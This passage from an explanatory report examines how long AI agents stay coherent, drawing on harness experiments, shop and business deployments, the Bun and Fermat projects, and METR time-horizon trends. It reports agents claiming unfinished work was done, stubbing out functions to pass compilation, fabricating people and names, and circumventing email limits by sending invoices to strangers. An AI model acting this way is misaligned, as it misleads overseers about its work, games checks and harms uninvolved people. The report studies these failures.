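| Agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Conversation and files restored, note added | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Files restored and note added, conversation kept | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Conversation and files restored, no note | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Conversation restored and note added, files kept | 43.9% | 63.5% |

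Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than doing nothing. The agent's history then describes an earlier state of the files, so the harness has in effect given the agent a false belief. Restoring without a note also worked poorly, since an agent that returns to the same point with the same information is likely to repeat its mistake.

A direct test of recovery started agents from identical copies of 50 runs that had already got stuck. Agents that could only continue finished 4 assignments, while agents that could rewind finished 15. Both groups received the same advice to try a different approach, so the advice cannot explain the difference.

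Restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts helped less consistently than rewinding. It raised the success rate on these assignments but lowered it from 78.7% to 70.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Rewinding raised the Terminal-Bench rate to 83.1%. A full restart discards good work along with bad. In one assignment, an agent restarted 26 times and repeatedly lost correct repairs it had already made.

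Rewinding will be less useful for an agent running a shop. The method restores files in a working folder, but it can't take back an email or a payment. The tested agents also received an accurate message whenever a submission fell short, which gave them a reason to rewind. A tea-shop agent that wrongly believes its oolong has arrived isn't told of the mistake until a customer complains.

### Planners, workers and checkers

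Another approach is to give each agent less to keep track of. Cursor began with agents of equal status that claimed tasks in a shared file. They held on to tasks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. They also avoided difficult work, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

Cursor then tried a planner, an executor that directed workers, and a judge that decided whether to start another round. This worked better, but the other agents had to wait for the slowest worker. When one executor took over planning, delegating and reviewing, it began to pause at random and claim that unfinished work was done. In the final design, planners divide up the project and write no code. Each worker completes a single task in its own copy of the code and reports back. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this system worked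 on a web browser for a week without intervention, made about 10 million tool calls, and peaked at roughly 1,000 saved changes an hour.

Lin says that errors stayed at a small, steady rate because other agents soon fixed them. The two-state model predicts this when recovery keeps pace with failure, but Lin gives no figures. The browser was also unfinished. Lin expected imperfections, and Fortune (2026) described Cursor's system as buggy, incomplete and expensive to run. Gorman (2026), in the opinion piece *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that such runs appear successful only because nobody notices the failures. This is a fair point about Lin's account, which is better evidence that the system kept working for a week than that the work was good. It is also hard to attribute the result to the planner design alone, since Cursor changed its models and instructions along the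 way.

Anthropic built a harness that combined a planner with a separate evaluator, which clicked through the finished program like a user. Its engineer asked for a video-game maker twice, once from Claude Opus 4.5 alone and once from the full harness. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls. The harness's game was playable, but the run cost over 20 times as much. Because each setup was run only once and the harness added several parts together, the comparison can't show which part helped or whether the extra spending alone would have been enough.

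The evaluator also had to be trained to be stricter, because at first it found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. When Claude Opus 4.6 arrived, the engineer stopped dividing the job into short stages, and the model still worked coherently for more than two hours to build a music program. But a final check found that the record button changed state without recording anything. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for work the model can't yet do reliably alone.

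More controlled tests suggest that the kind of check matters. Zhuang and colleagues had a safety model review every action before the agent took it. With GPT-5.4, this led to markedly worse results than no review, and with GPT-5.4 mini it made little difference. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to choose the best of several completed runs, which raised success on terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method suits programming better than live business, because a business owner can't run the same month several times and keep the best one.

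Feedback between attempts also helps, but it can lead agents to break code that already worked. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), programming agents met more requirements after each round of feedback, though later gains were smaller. But on the third attempt, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on tests of existing behaviour fell from 95% to 90%.

A checker must also decide when to leave an agent alone. Duan and colleagues used the few steps leading up to a desktop error to predict whether the agent would recover unaided. Their predictions were 74% to 77% accurate, depending on the model. They did not test whether acting on these predictions improved results.

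### Surviving a crash with a false belief

Over several weeks, a server may restart or a connection may fail, and durable execution keeps an agent from losing its place when this happens. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains, the software records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again but skips the completed steps and uses their recorded results. If the tea-shop agent ordered 40 boxes of oolong before the crash, it reads the supplier's recorded reply instead of ordering again.

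If the crash comes after the order goes out but before the software records the reply, the restored agent may place the order again. Ordinary programs can resend the same request with an identifying number, so the supplier can ignore the duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may write the request differently the second time, so a number derived from the request's text may not match the first one. They cite research in which restored agents could repeat actions, including payments.

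In Anthropic's similar setup, a new harness can read the log and resume from the last recorded event. Its published results for this redesign concern speed, with the typical wait for a first response falling by about 60%. Neither account compares how long agents stay coherent with and without durable execution. Durable execution helps agents recover from crashes by design, but there is no reason to expect it to correct their mistakes.

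The record preserves what the agent did and wrote, including any mistakes. In a run from *Failure as a Process* (2026), an agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It kept working in the wrong folder until step 23, when another command reported the problem. If the server had crashed at step 12, durable execution would have returned the agent to that step with the same mistaken assumption.

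Going back further doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues had Claude judge 95 failed runs from their logs. It concluded that restoring the agent to just before its error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it placed the fault in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgements, but Zhuang and colleagues' results without a note support the same conclusion. Removing a false belief requires checking it against the world. For example, a restarted shop agent could count its stock before it answers any emails.

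### What a coherence time belongs to

How long an agent stays coherent depends on both the model and its harness, so test results should identify both. GPT-5.4 completed 62% of Zhuang and colleagues' assignments in one harness and 88% when the same harness could rewind. On HandsOffBench, a fuller harness raised the best model's score from 31.5% to 38.5% of subtasks.

Rahman and colleagues appear to disagree, since they found that recovery depended on the task and its feedback, not on the harness. The two results are compatible if most ordinary harnesses help about equally. Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 succeeded between 58.5% and 67.1% of the time in Zhuang and colleagues' three harnesses. Adding the ability to rewind raised each harness's success rate by 16 to 26 percentage points, more than the original gap between the best and worst harnesses.

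Comparing models therefore requires running them in the same harness. Otherwise, a better harness may be mistaken for a better model. Lin reported that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early in Cursor's system, while Anthropic found that the model could work through a whole build in one continuous session. Both observations may be correct, but neither measures how the model would compare with another in a neutral harness.

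A single fixed harness can still favour one model. In the simpler MerchantBench harness, GPT-5.6 Sol earned about twice as much as Qwen3.7-Max, but in the fuller one Qwen3.7-Max earned slightly more. Restarts that help a model with context anxiety may only interrupt one without it. Running every model in at least two harnesses would show whether the ranking depends on the harness. Letting each developer choose its own harness is also reasonable, but the results would then compare complete systems, which is useful to buyers, rather than the models themselves.

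A test report should list the context window's size, when compaction happens, which notes the agent sees automatically, what checks it receives, and when the harness retries or restarts it. Restarts need particular care because a shop agent that restarts every night can never achieve a coherence time longer than a day if the clock starts again with each fresh context. If the clock runs from the first morning instead, the agent can achieve a month, but only if an unfulfilled promise from day 3 still counts against the agent that starts work on day 4.

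## What happens when agents run for days or weeks in the real world?

A real shop runs only once, whereas an evaluator can rerun a simulated one five times. Real customers also do things no designer planned for, and engineers often change the harness while the agent is working. Real deployments are therefore poor evidence about average failure rates, but they show which lapses happen outside tests and who corrects them.

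### A month with one refrigerator

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers about a month of the shop's operation. The agent, nicknamed Claudius and built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesalers.

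The shop lost money, mostly through poor judgement. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It priced metal cubes without research and sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could get for free from the refrigerator next to the shop, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. A fresh copy of the model might well have made the same mistakes on its first day.

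Two other mistakes look more like incoherence. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee questioned its discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, it also announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic gives no business reason for the reversal.

The best-known lapse began on the afternoon of 31 March. Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, although nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff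 replied that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security department.

Then the agent noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop.

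In the two-state model, this counts as a recovery, probably within a day. But the agent had only replaced one false belief with another that happened not to interfere with selling snacks, and its notes now included the imaginary meeting, which it could later read as fact. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent got out of it, so there is no basis for predicting how long the next one would last.

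### Seven machines and a chief executive

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), the agents running the machines used six different models, had over 500 users and made more than $14,000 in total sales. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, held a Happy Hour and sold $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent granted him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It calculated that he had $48,987 left after his other purchases. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The credit deal resembled Claude 3.5 Haiku's demand for $30,926.50 in the first Vending-Bench, in that the arithmetic was correct but the situation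 was absurd.

The agent recovered after someone asked whether the offer was viable. It compared about $493,345 of costs with $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track. Such interventions make it harder to measure how well an agent recovers on its own, because a recovery rate calculated from the shop's log depends partly on how attentive the customers are.

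Human approval also changes which lapses count as serious. A prankster copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The harness showed the agent only the sender's name, so the agent reasonably believed the request came from the employee, and the fault lay in the harness. Nobody received a $5 laptop, because a person still had to approve each purchase. If only lapses that cause real damage count as serious, an approval step like this lengthens the measured time to first serious incoherence without making the agent more coherent.

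The best sign of change over time is the agents' language, which seemed to grow more grandiose the longer they exchanged messages with themselves and each other. In one deployment, customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs could issue. After half an hour without a reply from its staff, the agent acting as chief executive was writing about nuclear apocalypse and the fall of its empire in its reasoning, and creating notes and tasks with no practical meaning. Andon Labs says that in extreme cases, agents stopped using their tools efficiently. This looks like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, except that the agents would be imitating their own tone instead of their own errors. However, nobody measured the escalation or tested what caused it.

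Some falsehoods had nothing to do with the length of the run or with forgetting. A customer-facing agent using the small model gpt-oss-20b claimed to have a pricing team. When Andon Labs' co-founder asked for names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real ones, then supplied four. In other cases, an agent gave a customer the wrong order status because the right information had left its context window.

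In December, Anthropic published *Project Vend* (2025), a second report on the office shop. The shop now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and it had four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could see what it had paid for each item, and it had a customer database and better web search. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure, because the new prompts made the agent research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them.

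The agent also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After Seymour Cash started, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some mornings, staff found that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". According to one message, the exchange had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. This chatting was clearly a loop and arguably goal drift, but it may not have been serious incoherence, since an office shop has few customers at night. More forceful prompts eventually stopped it.

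People still had to step in to correct other failures. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for one option. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. In another case, both agents were ready to sign a contract locking in a January price for onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. The onion mistake came from missing knowledge, whereas in the earlier case Claudius lost track of what the vote was about.

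The improvement between the two phases is real, but it can't be attributed to better coherence alone, because the models, tools and prompts all changed and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Anthropic also kept altering the setup, so a succession of different agents ran the shop over those months, and a single survival time for the whole period would mean little.

### Agents that choose their own business

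Later projects gave agents more freedom. The nonprofit Sage started the AI Village in April 2025. In it, several agents with their own computers pursue a shared goal, such as raising money for charity, while the public watches. They work only a few hours a day, so they do much less in a month than they would if they ran continuously. Andon Labs now lists a radio project, a market and a café alongside its vending tests.

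Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a shorter and much less supervised test. Seven agents, each built on a different leading model, were given a computer and a bank account holding $300, and had 72 hours to use them. Their instructions were to make as much money as they could, starting immediately. Together they made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and running the models cost about another $2,800.

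Almost all the agents slept for most of the time. The one built on Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row, over half the test. It had no customers and a three-day deadline, so the sleep is hard to justify as waiting for replies. Qwen3.7-Max was similarly idle for months in MerchantBench.

The most harmful agents were among the most purposeful. The Qwen 3.8 agent offered paid reviews of public computer code. When its email providers blocked it for sending too much, it found that the payment company Stripe emails every invoice to the recipient, so it sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to strangers who had ordered nothing. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales action. The Grok 4.5 agent promoted a résumé service to job seekers, one of whom complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. It also turned to invoices when it reached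 its email limit. Both agents behaved coherently, since they kept track of their goal and found a way around an obstacle, but they were badly misaligned. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices.

Zero revenue is weak evidence of incoherence, since the businesses attracted only 11 genuine visitors between them. If each visitor had a 2% chance of buying, the chance of even one sale would be about 20% (1 − 0.98¹¹), so a perfectly coherent agent would probably have earned nothing from the same traffic. Getting so few visitors may reflect poor marketing, but most people would also struggle to build an audience in three days.

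In early December 2026, Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs' test with real companies, listed 15 businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a service called Translated by Tomorrow. Ten had sold nothing, and the other five had made 12 sales between them. All 15 were losing money, with combined losses of $2,742.

An agent that spends nothing on its business will end with a higher balance than one that tries and fails. Exhibit Volume had the smallest loss, $18, but no sales, while the funeral printer made two sales and had the largest loss, $503. The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI similarly kept its $476. Most new businesses also lose money at first, so telling a bad idea from a slow start would take a longer record.

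Here too, running a fresh copy of the agent would help identify the cause. If the fresh copy would also invoice strangers, the length of the run did not cause that decision. If it would find customers while the long-running agent sits idle, something went wrong during the run. If a competent person could not sell the product either, the market explains the lack of sales.

### Two projects that took eleven days

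Some agents have worked for just as long with much better results. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that in May 2026, agents built on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

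Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The project still went wrong several times. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began to undo one another's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. They also wrote suspiciously long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. He watched the agents' output on most of the 11 days, and usually fixed faults by changing the process that had produced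 them instead of correcting the code by hand.

Bun's existing tests contain about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. After the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. By 14 May, every test passed on all six types of computer. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of Bun's Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude program, a sign that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

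In August 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. They rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. They took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

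The first attempts failed in a similar way to the tea shop. The agents made early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that stores each theorem as a separate item and links it to the smaller theorems it depends on. Agents could look up which theorems were still unproved, so the state of the project no longer had to fit in a single agent's context window.

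Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a timestamped log. At 10:10 a.m. on the ninth day, an agent found that a statement in one branch of the proof was false. The team corrected it and had proved the branch by 12:54. On the last morning, a false lemma passed one review, but a second agent worked through a case that the first had only argued about and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. The agents' forecasts were also often wrong. One forecast was "weeks" for a step that took two hours and sixteen minutes.

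Anthropic then repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The agents had no Prove2Me and no researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, and they shared a general-purpose database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. The job took 28.7 hours. It was easier than the first because the agents received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier project. The software also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining.

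### Why did these projects succeed?

The table sets the two groups side by side.

| Deployment | Length | Agents | Human help during the run | Automatic check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | 1 | Restocking, corrections from staff | None | Lost money |
| Andon Labs' machines | Months | One or more per site | Regular intervention, approval of purchases | None on business decisions | No meaningful profit |
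| Project Vend, second phase | Months | Up to 3 | Restocking, rescue from bad deals | None on business decisions | Mostly profitable weeks |
| Bottleneck Labs | Up to 72 hours | 7, working separately | Staff stopped harmful runs | None | No revenue |
| Bun | 11 days | Up to 64 at once | Sumner watched on most days | Compiler and a million checks | All tests passed |
| Fermat, first proof | 11 days | Dozens | Occasional priorities | Lean | Complete proof |
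| Fermat, second proof | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | None; automatic reminders | Lean | Complete proof |

The amount of human help does not explain why some deployments did better than others. The office shops struggled even though people corrected them almost daily, while the second Fermat team did better with no one correcting it. The kind of help may matter more. Sumner changed the instructions for all his agents whenever he found a recurring fault, whereas a customer who talks a shop agent out of one bad offer does not prevent it from making another.

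The technical projects went better than the businesses even though they were harder. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician holds a five-year grant to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which is far more difficult than restocking a refrigerator. But the technical projects had an unusual advantage, because Wiles's proof and Bun's Zig code already existed and the agents only had to translate them. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench had to invent something that strangers would pay for. The office shops also had customers who tried to trick them several times a day.

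Automatic checking is a stronger candidate explanation. Lean rejects an invalid proof, while a shop agent that quotes too low a price may never be corrected. FeatureArc also supports this explanation, since its programming agents rarely noticed earlier errors when they weren't told the test results. But checking can't be the whole explanation, because the failed Fermat attempts also used Lean, which could reject a false step but couldn't show the agents what the others were doing. Checks can also miss faults, as when the empty functions in Bun compiled without errors.

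Dividing the work among many agents gives each one less to keep track of and lets others catch its mistakes. Suppose each of Bun's 1,448 files has a 5% chance of a serious error, and each of two reviewers misses 30% of such errors. Without review, about 72 files would be bad. With review, between 6 and 7 would be bad if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, but more would probably remain because the agents all use the same model. The tests catch much of what remains.

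Short sessions are common in these projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes another project, in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. Each agent averaged about 125 sessions, so the project's length doesn't show how long any one session stayed coherent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) supports this division of labour. It finds that agents cooperate well when each treats the other as a tool, with a defined request and result, but have trouble when they treat each other as long-lived peers.

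Agents do not have to be short-lived, however. On the tenth day of the Fermat project, an agent credited its quick success to a proof it had written "on Friday", two days before. In the second Fermat run, each agent wrote an average of about two million tokens, twice the size of a current context window. These agents had some continuity over long stretches of work, and the database or the platform stored what they couldn't keep in context.

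The most plausible explanation is that frequent, reliable checks and a shared record of the work keep most errors short-lived and the agents' picture of the project up to date. The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, though, because Anthropic makes the models behind the technical successes and chose which projects to publicize, while the reports on the business tests covered every agent that was run. A fairer test would repeat a project like Bun's but withhold the test results from the agents for the first week. If the code then deteriorated as it does in SlopCodeBench, checking would be the main reason for the technical successes.

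### Could an outsider time the first lapse?

To calculate an agent's time to first serious incoherence, an outsider needs a record of when the run began, what the agent did and saw at each step, and what was true at the time. The record must also show every human intervention, every change to the harness, and why the run ended.

Bottleneck Labs comes closest among the businesses. Its software saved screenshots and recorded every message, tool call and piece of written reasoning, and anyone can download the logs. An outsider could define a serious lapse, apply that definition to all seven agents and publish a survival curve. The curve would be rough, since seven 72-hour runs provide at most 21 agent-days. The outsider would also have to decide how to classify the invoices in the two halted runs. Those runs failed before staff intervened if the invoices count as a lapse, but they are censored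 if the invoices count as coherent misconduct.

Failures in the office shops are harder to date. Anthropic dates the start of the identity episode to an afternoon, but says only that the false payment account, which may have come first, lasted "for a time". Andon Labs' report contains anonymized excerpts, some shortened. The company could date failures more precisely from its complete logs, but not from its live monitoring alone. To save money, it shows the models that monitor its agents only a small window of messages, so they often can't tell whether a statement is true. Sales and balances, which are the figures listed for Make Me a Million-Bench, would not be enough to date failures either.

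For Bun, 6,502 timestamped commits (saved changes to the code) show when each accepted correction was made, but not when an agent first misunderstood its task. The Fermat log gives start and end times for some errors. For example, 2 hours and 44 minutes passed between the discovery of the false statement and the proof of its branch. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts, partly because they were interesting, so they can't be used to calculate an average duration. The platform's complete record of submissions and rejections would be a better source.

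An outsider would also have to decide how to count sleep. Suppose an agent works for ten hours, sleeps for 40, works for ten more and then makes a serious mistake. It lasted 60 hours in total but was active for only 20. An agent that sleeps through the whole test will have a perfect record unless the rule counts neglect as a lapse.

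## What do task-length trends measure, and how fast are they rising?

METR's 50% time horizon, the best-known measure of long AI work, rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. It doesn't time the agent, so it avoids the problem of how to count sleep. For the leading models, the horizon has reached about a working week, up from about an hour in early 2025, but this doesn't show that an agent can work alone for a week.

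### From timed people to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its estimates, describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score each result.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth fails, the length is 2 hours.
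3. An agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's success at different task lengths, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic, which here means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If *t* is the human time and *p* the chance of success,

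ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α is higher for a more capable agent and β sets how steeply success falls. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(ln 4 / β). In METR's first study that factor was between four and six, so β was about 0.6. An invented agent with this slope and a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have these chances:

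| Human time for the task | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99.5% | 96% | 80% | 50% | 23% |

The curve summarises results but doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles, calls the logistic shape convenient and says it doesn't describe how a model's reasoning degrades. A curve based on exponential decay ranked the models in much the same order.

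Near its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Many failures near the horizon therefore come from tasks that the agent fails every time. The cause seems more likely to be a missing ability than an agent accidentally losing track of its work, although an agent could also lose track in the same place on every attempt.

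### From seven months to under four

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimates have risen quickly since then. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained the focus on task length by noting that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, which encouraged people to read the horizon as a measure of coherence.

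| Estimate | Task suite | Doubling time | A leading model's 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks | 7 months, since 2019 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about 1 hour (0.5 to 1.6) |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks | 4.3 months, since 2023 | Claude Opus 4.5: 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| February 2026 | 228 tasks | – | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | 3.6 months | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |

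The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, 6.9-fold if it doubles every 4.3 months, and tenfold at 3.6 months. Some of the apparent acceleration in the table comes from changes to the task suite. In January 2026, METR compared its old and new suites on models released since 2023. The doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, although the two sets of models mostly overlapped. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper because the GPT-4 models came earlier.

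November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within the interval around the January estimate (107 to 161 days), so it is not clear evidence of a further speed-up. The estimate also depends on the starting date. The same January data gave a doubling time of 89 days, shorter than November's, when only models released since 2024 were counted.

The horizon estimates were also becoming less certain. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. A model that solves most of the long tasks would get similar results whether its true horizon were 15 hours or 50. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task suite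 as nearly saturated.

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap that corresponds to about 16 months of progress at the January rate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also put a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

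The measurements were noisy, but they rose faster than expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled forecasting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Within two months she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is already close to her 40-hour figure.

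### The November update

METR responded to the saturated suite on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The suite now includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

The headline figures, a working-week horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months, reached the public mainly through the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for both figures. It gives no interval for either and reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the working week is only a rough figure. If it means 40 hours, it lies inside February's interval for Opus 4.6. Those two measurements alone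 therefore could not establish that horizons grew between February and November, and the evidence for growth comes from the whole series of models.

The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one exercise, they designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

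METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would choose to build. The suite has few tasks of this kind, and nobody can yet give a doubling time for judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends in work that is hard to verify will remain difficult to establish.

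Training probably explains part of the gap. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so it needs a way to recognise it. A test suite can check a program in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is any good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR (2026) also limited its claim that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 to "verifiable tasks".

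An agent running a tea shop learns within seconds whether an order was in the right format, but it learns only after weeks whether stocking a new oolong was a good decision.

Models also do worse on real office work than the headline task-length figures suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite.

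To measure this difference, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used general capability scores to estimate the 80% horizons that METR's method would give for particular models, then compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, those figures were about 16 minutes for OpenAI (after an adjustment) and nine minutes for Google.

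Ratios this large are weaker evidence of poor performance than they seem, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of the requests in an office are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If 19% were impossible, it would be about 32 times shorter. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison, and his estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's measurements. It is safer to conclude only that horizons are shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, without relying on a particular ratio.

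### Two checks on the trend

METR's formula assumes that doubling the human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question at the same time. They gave every task its own difficulty θ and let the data decide how it depends on human time:

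ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − βθ, where θ = *f*(log₂ *t*) + differences between individual tasks and families of tasks.

In METR's version, *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never fall. Their fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 5 minutes. A model needs only a small improvement to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger one to move it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

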